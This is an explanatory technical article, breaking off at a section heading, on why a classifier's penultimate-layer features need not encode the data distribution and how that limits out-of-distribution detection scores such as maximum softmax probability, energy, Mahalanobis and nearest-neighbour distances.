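# Why a classifier's features leave out much of the data distribution, and what this does to the detection of unknown inputs

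## What are penultimate-layer features, and how are they used to spot unknown inputs?

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A series of layers turns the input into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and a final linear layer turns that vector into a score for each class. The vector's entries are called penultimate-layer features because they come from the layer before the last.

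A classifier with ten classes assigns every picture to one of them, even a picture of something that its training data never contained. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing such inputs so that somebody can handle them differently. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag the case for a human. Many detection methods leave the trained classifier as it is and examine its feature vector, or the class scores computed from that vector. *SABRE* (2026), a method for choosing among such detectors, describes them as practical because they avoid the cost and instability of retraining.

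### One image, from pixels to loss

A photograph of a truck from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a network receives it as 3,072 numbers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, to reduce these to a feature vector h(x) of 512 numbers. For the larger pictures of ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, the paper uses a ResNet-50, which reduces 150,528 input values to 2,048 features.

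The last step before the feature vector discards information. Each feature begins as a small grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern shows up at each place in the image, and the network keeps only the grid's average. Grids with the values 8, 0, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 2 therefore both become 2. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report in *Catalyst* that existing detectors improve when they also receive other statistics of each grid, such as its maximum and spread.

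Next comes the classifier head, the last linear layer. In the notation of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, it computes Wh + b. The matrix W has one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. The results are the logits z₁, …, z_C, one for each of the C classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

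p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

Suppose there are only three classes and the truck picture receives logits of 5 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for ship. The softmax turns these into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the network's estimate of the class posterior p(y|x), which is the probability of each known class given the input.

Training compares the estimate with the label using the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p(y|x), where y is the correct class. The loss for the truck picture is 0.066, and it would be 0.86 if the truck logit were 2 instead of 5. Training adjusts the head and all the earlier layers together to lower the average loss over the training set. The standard objective consists only of this average loss and, usually, a mild penalty on large weights.

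### Which inputs count as unknown

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or unknown input, comes from a different one. Even a new camera changes the distribution, so most benchmarks use a narrower definition. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes that the training data lacked, from covariate shift, where the lighting, style or image quality changes. It counts only new classes as OOD, so a classifier is still expected to recognize a truck photographed at dusk.

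Some new classes resemble the training data far more than others. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, calls a test set near-OOD if only the classes are new, and far-OOD if there is also an obvious change of domain. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, pictures from CIFAR-100 are near-OOD because they show other kinds of object but have the same format and source. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection are usually far-OOD for the same classifier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a set from the same source as the training data in every near-OOD group, so the new classes are almost the only difference a detector can use.

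Which collections count as near or far is partly a convention. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the distance between collections with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions, and sorted them into near, mid and far. SVHN was mid for CIFAR classifiers and far for a classifier trained on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

The distinction matters because detecting each kind of input requires different information in the features. A house number differs from the CIFAR photographs in colour, texture and layout, and a trace of any of these in h(x) may be enough to detect it. A new animal in the same style of photograph shares all of these with the training data, so it can be detected only if the features encode the particular property that distinguishes it from the known classes.

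### Measuring a detector

A detector reduces each input to a single score and calls the input unknown when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a higher score means a more unusual input. Twenty known images score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five unknown images score 8.5, 15.5, 18.5, 19.5 and 25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown image scores as more unusual than a random known one. The unknown image at 8.5 outranks eight known images, and the other four outrank 15, 18, 19 and 20 known images. The unknown image therefore ranks higher in 80 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

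FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. In this example, the threshold accepts everything up to 19. Three of the five unknown images fall below it, so FPR@95 is 60%. "Positive" means "accepted as known", so a missed unknown counts as a false positive. The designer can set the threshold from known data alone, as Sun and colleagues point out. The example also shows how a detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR@95, because a few unusual known images can raise the threshold enough to accept many unknown ones.

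### Two scores from the logits

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

MSP(x) = max over c of p(c|x)

A low score marks the input as unusual. The score measures how clearly one known class beats the rest, but its absolute value can be very misleading. One classifier of handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. Real digits tended to receive even higher confidence, so ranking inputs by confidence was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.90.

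Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the winning probability with a quantity they call energy:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

High energy marks the input as unusual. In the truck example, subtracting 3 from every logit turns 5, 2, 1 into 2, −1, −2. The top softmax probability stays at 0.936 because the common factor cancels, but the energy rises from −5.07 to −2.07. Energy therefore depends on the overall level of the logits, while the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had similar top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Over six collections of unknown images, switching from the softmax score to energy lowered the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%, though the AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to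 0.919.

Both scores have what *CORE* (2026) calls a blind spot. The logits depend only on the part of the feature vector that lies in the span of the rows of W. With 512 features and ten classes, the vector can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. These directions make up the null space of the head. Two images whose features differ only in this null space receive the same softmax score and the same energy.

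### Two scores from the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back one layer and measured distances in the feature space itself. Their method first computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class. It then subtracts from every training vector the average of its own class and computes one covariance matrix Σ from everything left over, which describes how much the features normally vary in each direction. A new input's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

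M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the usual variance in that direction. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to the score where the variance is 1, and 100 where the variance is 0.01. Even a small deviation can therefore raise the score a lot in a direction where the features normally vary little.

Lee and colleagues justified the formula by assuming that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. That assumption looks doubtful, because the features failed a normality test that Sun and colleagues ran. To find out why the score works anyway, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, sorted the 512 feature directions of a CIFAR-10 network by how much the training data vary along them. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy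 with only the first nine directions, as good as with all 512, but only 20.5% with the other 503. A Mahalanobis distance that used only those 503 directions and ignored the classes still separated images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.939, the same as the original score. Much of the Mahalanobis distance's ability to detect unknown inputs therefore comes from directions that classification barely uses.

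The k-nearest-neighbour distance does without any assumption about shape. Sun and colleagues rescale every feature vector to length 1, z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, store the rescaled vectors of the training images, and measure how far the new vector lies from the k-th closest of them:

r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍k₎‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. The score measures how densely training examples surround the new input. Without the rescaling, FPR@95 was about 61 percentage points higher in their ImageNet test. Known images tend to have longer feature vectors than unknown ones, and long vectors lie far apart even when they point in similar directions.

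Their results also show that near-OOD inputs can be much harder to detect. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 11% of the images from five collections of scenes, textures and house numbers, but 39% of those from CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set.

The table compares the four scores on networks trained for classification. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR@95. The third results column comes from *MahaVar* (2026), which uses six unknown datasets. Two of these, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, are the near-OOD sets that OpenOOD assigns to classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The networks and unknown images differ between columns, so the scores can be compared fairly only within a column.

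| Score | CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues | ImageNet, Sun and colleagues | Six collections, *MahaVar* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.909, 58% | 0.820, 67% | 0.787, 80% |
| Energy | 0.931, 38% | 0.862, 58% | 0.803, 78% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.865, 38% | 0.555, 87% | 0.669, 91% |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 0.946, 29% | 0.844, 55% | 0.784, 79% |

No score is best on every test, and averages hide large differences between datasets. On the CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of house numbers and 84% of scene photographs from the Places365 collection. On ImageNet it was close to guessing. Rescaling the features to length 1 first corrects part of this weakness. That variant reaches an AUROC of 0.828 in the *MahaVar* comparison, better than any of the four scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the ranking of detectors follows measurable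 properties of the feature geometry, so a score that works well on one network may work badly on another. In the 2026 figures, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, each of the four scores also accepted more than three quarters of the unknown ones.

### What no score can get around

All four formulas are computed from h(x). If a truck and some object outside the known classes have the same feature vector, they also have the same logits and the same distances, so no choice of formula or threshold will separate them.

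Mutual information measures how much can be learned about an input from its features. The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, if images are divided among ten equally common classes and the features always determine an image's class, the features and the label share log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Further processing of the features can reduce their mutual information with a property of the input but can never increase it, so no score computed from h(x) can recover information that h(x) lacks.

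The designer of a classifier has only indirect control over what its features represent. The designer chooses a loss, an architecture and a training set, and training then determines the features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to tell trucks from cars does not have to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, and may confidently label a dog a truck.

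Researchers worried that classifiers' features leave out information about the input before the energy and nearest-neighbour scores were introduced. In *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) wrote that training for correct class probabilities does not encourage a network's outputs to encode information about the input, so they also trained the network to reconstruct the input. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) observed that a network can ignore whatever does not help classification. They used the term "feature collapse" for cases where an unknown input's features fall among those of known inputs.

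## Why does a classification loss not ask for the data distribution?

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the network's class probabilities and the labels. The location of its minimum and the gradients it passes back through the logits to the features determine how much the loss leaves unconstrained.

### The minimum lies at the class posterior

Let p(y|x) be the true class posterior and q(y|x) the network's estimate of it. Over the whole data distribution, the cross-entropy loss is

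L = average over x of [ H(p(·|x)) + KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)) ]

The entropy H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, and no network can reduce it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate is from the true posterior and equals zero only when the two agree. A sufficiently flexible network therefore minimizes the loss by outputting the true posterior for every input.

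A classification loss is an average over inputs, and the data distribution p(x) only sets how much each input counts. If one kind of truck photograph is a thousand times as common as another, it counts a thousand times as much in the loss, but the target for both is still the probability that the picture shows a truck. A network too small to fit everything will fit the common pictures better, so its errors may depend partly on p(x), but this dependence weakens as the fit improves.

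Bayes' rule divides by the input's overall density, so the class posterior does not show how probable the input is. With two equally common classes, the posterior for "truck" is the density of the input among trucks divided by the sum of its densities among trucks and cars. Densities of 0.08 and 0.02 give a posterior of 0.8, and so do densities of 0.00008 and 0.00002, although the second input is a thousand times less probable. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, call this a fundamental challenge for detection, because a classifier estimates the posterior and lacks the likelihood that a detector would ideally use. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) write in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* that in standard training, p(x) "is not being optimized at all".

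### Sufficient and minimal features

The same reasoning applies to the features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A representation h of the input x is sufficient for the label y if I(x; y | h) = 0, which means that the input provides no information about the label beyond what the features already provide. A sufficient representation is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient representation, so it contains only information that every sufficient representation must contain.

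With the best possible head on top, the lowest loss that features h allow is

H(y|h) = H(y|x) + I(x; y | h)

The first term on the right is the unavoidable uncertainty about the label. The second is the extra loss from features that have lost class information, and it is zero when the features are sufficient. With a linear head, the class information must also be linearly readable. The loss does not depend on anything else in the features.

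Very different representations meet this condition. The raw input is sufficient because it loses no information about the label. The list of true class probabilities is also sufficient, and it is minimal because any sufficient representation determines it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the input has 3,072 numbers, while the list has only nine free ones because the ten probabilities sum to one. The minimum loss is the same for both, and for everything in between, such as features that record the class and the lighting but not the background.

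Arguments that classification training must discard information usually start from a stronger objective than cross-entropy. *Domain Feature Collapse* analyses I(x; h) − β I(h; y), where β sets the weight of class information relative to compression. The first term penalizes all information that the features keep about the input, so the optimum is a minimal representation. Cross-entropy has no such penalty. The paper acknowledges that an oversized network with little regularization may never reach the minimal representation, and researchers dispute how much ordinary training compresses features at all.

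### A level of the logits that the loss leaves free

The energy score may look like a way around this, because its derivation links the logits to a density. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to reread the logits of any classifier as a model of inputs and labels together:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities over all inputs and labels add up to one. Summing over the labels gives a density for the input alone, p(x) = (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)) / Z. The negative logarithm of this density is the energy E(x) plus log Z. Since log Z is the same for every input, ranking inputs from lowest to highest energy would rank them from highest to lowest density under this model.

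But ordinary training does not fit this density to the data. As the truck example showed, adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax or the loss. Sustek and colleagues point out that this amount can be any function c(x) of the input. Two classifiers can therefore give the same class probabilities for every input but rank house numbers and trucks in opposite orders of probability. Grathwohl and colleagues call this choice of c(x) an extra degree of freedom hidden in the logits, and they use it to train a density.

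A small rearrangement separates the part of the energy that the posterior fixes from the part that it does not. With m(x) for the average of the C logits,

E(x) = −m(x) + (log p(1|x) + … + log p(C|x)) / C

The truck picture with logits 5, 2 and 1 has an average logit of 2.67 and an average log probability of −2.40. Its energy is the second minus the first, or −5.07. The class probabilities determine the average log probability, but nothing in the loss determines the average logit.

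Liu and colleagues claim that the energy score is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, arguing that training lowers the energy of the training data. The gradient of the loss on the logits is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Kim (2026) points out in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* that the entries of p − y add up to zero. A small gradient step on the logits therefore raises the correct logit by as much as it lowers all the others combined, and the average logit does not change.

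The energy still changes by about −η(p_y − Σ p_c²), which is negative whenever the correct class already has the highest probability. Liu and colleagues are right that training tends to lower the energy of the images it fits. But in this calculation the energy falls because the logits move apart and the network becomes more confident of the class. The network can become more confident that an image shows a truck even if similar images are rare in the data.

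### What sets the level in practice

With plain gradient descent, the random starting weights and weight decay determine the average logit. The gradient on the head's weight row for class c is (p_c − y_c)h, and these gradients sum to zero over the classes. The average row therefore keeps its initial value, or shrinks towards zero with weight decay. Once it is close to zero, the average logit is nearly the same for every input, and the energy is a function of the class probabilities up to a constant. The energy can still detect unknown inputs better than the maximum softmax probability, because it averages the logarithms of all the class probabilities and so distinguishes images whose top probabilities are both close to 1.

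The cancellation is not exact with adaptive optimizers, which rescale the step for each weight separately. The resulting drift has caused trouble in language models, which end in the same kind of softmax, with one class per word fragment. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports that in models without weight decay, the logits could become very negative towards the end of training. The remedy was a penalty on (log Z)². Here Z is the sum of the exponentials of one input's logits, so log Z is minus the energy. The OLMo 2 language models use this penalty with a weight of 0.0001, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

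*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to subtract the average row from the head's weights so that the average logit is always zero. Kim shows that for a head without a constant term b, this changes neither the class probabilities nor the cross-entropy. Doing the same to a trained image classifier would leave its accuracy unchanged, but would change its energy scores wherever the average logit had differed between images.

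There is some evidence that the free level of the logits harms detection. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. An earlier detector averaged each node's energy with that of its neighbours, so one extreme score could distort several others. The paper added two training penalties, on differences in the length of the logit vector and on differences in the sum of the logits. On the Cora graph, FPR@95 fell from 73% to 26% for unknown nodes made by altering the graph's links, but only from 31% to 29% for unknown nodes from classes left out of training. Because the method used both penalties together, the larger gain can't be attributed to fixing the level alone, and the smaller gain suggests that stabilizing the scores does little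 to help detect new classes.

### Does a trained density do better?

To make a classifier also learn the data distribution, Grathwohl and colleagues added an objective for p(x) to the usual cross-entropy loss for p(y|x). The added objective lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model generates. The trained network classified CIFAR-10 with 92.9% accuracy and generated recognizable pictures. However, its density detected images of house numbers as unknown inputs with an AUROC of only 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the same network's maximum softmax probability.

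Liu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.91 on house numbers using the energy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, whose training objective did not tie the energy to a density. One of the paper's reviewers noticed the puzzle, because the formulas for the two scores differ only by a constant. The comparison is loose, since the networks and training methods differed. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the energy score works on ordinary classifiers because it approximates p(x). A likelier explanation is that house numbers give weaker evidence for any known class.

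The absence of p(x) from the loss explains why the features need not contain what a detector requires, but supplying a density estimate does not guarantee good detection. Glow, a generative model that can compute the exact density it assigns to each image, had an AUROC of 0.05 for house numbers in the comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues. It assigned almost every house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) also found that energy-based density models did not generally beat other density estimators.

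The free level is more useful when training sets it directly, using outside examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier with a penalty that pushes energy below one limit for known images and above another for a large, varied set of outside images. This lowered the average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 from 33% to 3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution of this combined objective has the same class probabilities on known data as ordinary cross-entropy, so the penalty fixes something that classification leaves undetermined.

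Burapacheep and Li instead restrict the features by scaling every feature vector to length 1. They assume that the features of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution on the resulting sphere. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm of the softmax denominator then equals the log density of the features, up to scale and a constant. Training does not test this assumption, because a further factor g(h) common to every class density would cancel from the posterior, as c(x) does, and leave the loss unchanged. Even a correct density of the features is not a density of the images, since different images can share a feature vector.

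### The gradient that reaches the features

A loss can also influence features through the path that training takes to its minimum. Here the size of the head sets a limit. The logits are Wh + b, so the chain rule turns the logit gradient p − y into a gradient on the features:

∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

For the truck picture, the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 give p − y = (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). If w_truck, w_car and w_ship are the three rows of W, the feature gradient is

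0.047 (w_car − w_truck) + 0.017 (w_ship − w_truck)

Gradient descent moves against this vector, which shifts the features towards the truck row and away from the other two. The entries of p − y sum to zero, so the gradient is always a combination of differences between rows, and C rows have at most C − 1 independent differences. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features therefore receives a direct gradient in at most nine directions at any moment, and none in the other 503. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features receives one in up to 999 directions, almost half of the total.

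Of the 503 remaining directions, at least 502 are in the null space of the head. The other can raise or lower all the logits together, which changes the energy but not the class probabilities. Kamoi and Kobayashi also split the feature space into nine and 503 directions, but they chose theirs by the variance of the training features, so the two splits may not be the same.

It would be wrong to conclude that the 503 directions stay as they were at the start of training. The head changes as it learns, so the nine directions rotate. More importantly, training does not adjust the features themselves. It adjusts the weights of the earlier layers, which many features share. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to those weights. A small step of size η on image x changes the features of another image x′ by approximately

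Δh(x′) = −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ Wᵀ(p − y)

The product J(x′)J(x)ᵀ can turn a gradient along nine directions into a change in the features along any of the 512. Suppose an earlier layer computes a number u, the features are h₁ = u and h₂ = 2u, and the head gives h₂ a weight of zero. A step that raises u by 0.1 to improve the classification also raises h₂ by 0.2. The change in h₂ does not affect the loss, but it happens because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same weights.

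*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) describes the penultimate layer as trained to extract features that separate the known classes. This is accurate for the directions that the classification head uses. The content of the other directions is a by-product of training and may be informative or nearly empty.

### What decides the rest

The features of a network with random weights already contain a good deal of information about the input, because different images produce different features. Whether they still contain it after training depends largely on training choices that engineers usually make to improve accuracy.

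Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly less than 1 at each step. The gradient restores weights that help reduce the loss, while unused weights shrink. But many weights serve several purposes. An edge filter in an early layer may help detect the outlines of trucks and also respond to the outline of a dog. As long as the network uses the filter to recognize trucks, the filter will keep responding to dogs, and that response can pass to later layers.

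Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored, cropped or recoloured ones, with the label unchanged. To reach the lowest loss, the network must then give every copy of an image the same class probabilities. For recoloured copies, it can do this by removing colour from the features or by recording colour in a direction to which the head gives no weight. The class probabilities, and therefore the loss, can be the same in both cases.

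Networks also tend to learn simple cues early, and success with one cue weakens the training signal for the others. When the truck logit in the example rises from 5 to 8, the truck probability rises from 0.936 to 0.997, and the error p − y on that class becomes about nineteen times smaller. If wheels alone were enough for this, further training on the picture would do little to teach the network the shape of the cab or the load. Learning those details would improve the loss only slightly, but a detector might need them to reject an unfamiliar vehicle with wheels.

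In this sense, a designer has limited control over what the features contain. Low loss on known data is good evidence that the features contain class information, but it is not evidence of whether they contain any other information.

### Two variables, one of them irrelevant

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a toy problem in which each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped by noise. The best possible classifier uses only x₁. Suppose a test input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1,000.

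The natural log of an input's density is −log(2π) − (x₁² + x₂²)/2. This is −2.3 for (1, 0) and 500,000 lower for (1, 1000), so the density at the second input is smaller by a factor of about 10 to the power of 217,000. Both inputs have the same posterior. If noise flips 5% of labels, each has a 95% probability of belonging to the positive class, and a classifier that has learned the problem perfectly gives both the same softmax score.

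The following example extends the paper's argument with invented settings and is not one of its results. Let the features be h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = a·x₂, where the weight a starts at 1, and let the head give h₂ a weight of exactly zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to a is then zero, so only weight decay changes a. With a weight decay of 0.0005 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a by 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, a has shrunk to 0.0067.

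The effect on detection depends on the distance used. Euclidean distance uses the features as they are, while a whitened distance, such as the Mahalanobis distance, divides by their usual spread. A shrinkage-regularized distance does the same after adding a small constant, here 0.01, to every variance, which keeps the division stable when some variances are close to zero. The table shows the size of the deviation in h₂ under each distance, for a moderately extreme input with x₂ = 10 and for the original test input.

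| Distance | x₂ = 10, before decay | x₂ = 10, after decay | x₂ = 1,000, after decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 10 | 0.067 | 6.7 |
| Whitened | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Shrinkage-regularized | 9.95 | 0.67 | 67 |

After the decay, x₂ = 1,000 is still unusual by all three distances. An input with x₂ = 10 is ten standard deviations from the training data, but it is still unusual only by the whitened distance. Its Euclidean deviation is 0.067, much smaller than the variation in h₁ within a class, which is about 0.6. Its regularized deviation is only 0.67 standard deviations. The whitened distance is unchanged because the decay shrank the training spread of h₂ by the same factor as the deviation.

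That advantage depends on very small values being exact. If the network added random noise with a variance of 0.01 to h₂, the whitened distance would lose the signal just as the regularized one does. The outcome also depends on the weight decay, which doesn't affect the classifier's predictions here. A weight decay of 0.0001 would leave 37% of the starting value of a, and no weight decay would leave all of it. In real networks, a head rarely gives a feature exactly zero weight, learning rates usually fall during training, and normalization layers can restore the scale of a feature whose incoming weights have shrunk.

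Van Amersfoort and colleagues do not conclude that a classifier should always preserve x₂. If the two numbers are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about a very abnormal x₂. But if x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the model should ignore it, however extreme it is. The training data and the loss are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine whether x₂ should be preserved.

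Whether (1, 1000) is an unknown input depends on the definition. *COOkeD* uses a narrow one, which counts only inputs from new classes. Under that definition (1, 1000) is known, because the sign of x₁ still determines its label, and a detector would be wrong to reject it. Ignoring a variable becomes harmful when that variable distinguishes a new class from the known ones, as with the network that learned to tell trucks from cars and was then given an image of a dog.

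Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that forcing a network to respond to every change in its input can make accurate classification harder. Their method adds a penalty that encourages this sensitivity, but it keeps convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that moving an object across the image does not change what it is. Someone has to decide whether each variable matters to the classification, using knowledge that the labels do not contain.

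## Is the information removed, or only suppressed?

In the two-variable example, a detector could miss an extreme value of x₂ for three reasons. If the weight a in h₂ = a·x₂ is exactly zero, the features are the same for every value of x₂, so the information is removed and cannot be recovered from them. If a has shrunk to 0.0067, the information is suppressed but still present at a low amplitude, and a whitened distance can detect it. If a is still 1 but the detector uses only the logits, to which h₂ contributes nothing, the information is in the features but unread.

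A new detection formula can use unread information and sometimes suppressed information. To use removed information, a detector needs a different network or a layer that still contains it.

### The claim that training compresses the input

The best-known argument that the information is removed comes from the information bottleneck, the objective I(x; h) − β I(h; y) that *Domain Feature Collapse* analyses. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a trained network approach this objective's best possible trade-off between compressing the input and keeping class information, even though cross-entropy has no compression term.

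Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a network small enough to measure. Its input was 12 binary digits, and all 4,096 patterns were equally likely, so the input carried 12 bits of information. The patterns fell into 64 groups and the label depended only on the group, so sufficient features needed to keep at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The neurons used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate I(x; h), they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into.

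The estimated information about the label rose quickly, and then the estimated information about the input fell slowly for most of the training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch. They believed that this compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit, and they expected larger networks to behave the same way. If they were right, a classifier that had long since learned the labels would still be erasing information that a detector needs.

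### What the estimates measured

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result with tanh in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), then replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU layers did not compress, either in the small network or in a larger one trained on handwritten digits. The tanh networks still compressed when every training step used the whole training set, so random batches were not the cause of the compression.

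The bins explain much of this. If a neuron computes tanh(5x), inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of about 0.99991 and 0.999999996. Both fall in the top bin, which runs from 0.933 to 1, so the estimate counts the two inputs as identical. As the weights grow during training, more outputs land in the two outermost bins and the estimate falls. But the outputs still differ in 32-bit arithmetic, so the network has not merged the inputs. In 16-bit arithmetic, both outputs round to 1 and the difference is lost.

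*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) states that if a network adds no random noise and its activation functions always increase, as tanh does, then different inputs almost always receive different features. The true mutual information stays at 12 bits throughout training for the 4,096 patterns, and is infinite for inputs that vary continuously. The fall recorded in earlier experiments must therefore be an estimation error, and with small enough bins the estimate does approach 12 bits.

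Features can have infinite mutual information with the input and still leave out part of it. In the two-variable example with a = 0, the feature h₁ = x₁ is a real number with unlimited decimal places, so the features share infinite information with the input but none with x₂.

Without noise, x₂ and h₂ share infinite information both before and after a decays from 1 to 0.0067. Adding noise to h₂ makes the shared information finite, but the amount then depends on the noise. If x₂ has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of σ², x₂ and h₂ share ½ log₂(1 + a²/σ²) bits. With σ² = 0.01, the decay lowers the shared information from 3.3 bits to 0.003.

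Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not, and used a noisy measurement to track the information about each group separately. The information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first rose and then fell, while the information about the other 30 grew and the total showed no compression. This supports a weaker form of the part of the bottleneck theory that matters most for detection, namely that training can selectively weaken what the task does not need. Since the network was linear and the noise existed only in the measurement, the information may have been suppressed rather than removed.

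Goldfeld and colleagues also trained networks with real noise in their neurons and found that information about the input fell when inputs of the same class moved close together in the feature space. In a noise-free network for handwritten digits, however, almost all of 10,000 images produced a unique pattern of positive and negative neuron outputs in the hidden layers. The features could therefore identify nearly every image, even though training had pulled images of the same digit closer together.

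### Networks in which the information is finite

The dispute has continued. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that the compression in tanh networks was not a real loss of information, but tries to rebuild the theory on a different basis. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the bottleneck to language models and describes their training as lossy compression.

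Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite information by studying layers whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Even for these layers, estimating the information takes a lot of data. Ten binary neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, about the most that 10,000 test images can cover reliably. With wider layers, every image tends to get its own pattern, and the estimate approaches log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, regardless of the true value. For a layer of eight neurons with 8-bit outputs, a reliable estimate would take about 10³⁵ samples. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that many earlier measurements are unreliable.

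They trained 375 binary networks and, with a few slightly wider exceptions, measured only layers narrow enough for the estimate. Information about the input usually fell by at least a quarter from its peak. In one network for handwritten digits, a ten-neuron layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, which suggests that most images of the same digit had come to share one pattern. Sharing a pattern removes information in the strict sense, because no later computation on the layer's output can tell those images apart. The result shows that training can remove information, but not that it usually does so in an image classifier, because a ten-neuron binary layer can hold far less information than 512 real-valued features.

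Compression did not reliably improve accuracy either. The rank correlation between retained information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86 across layers and tasks. A layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant details or by failing to learn the task.

### Information that a reader can use

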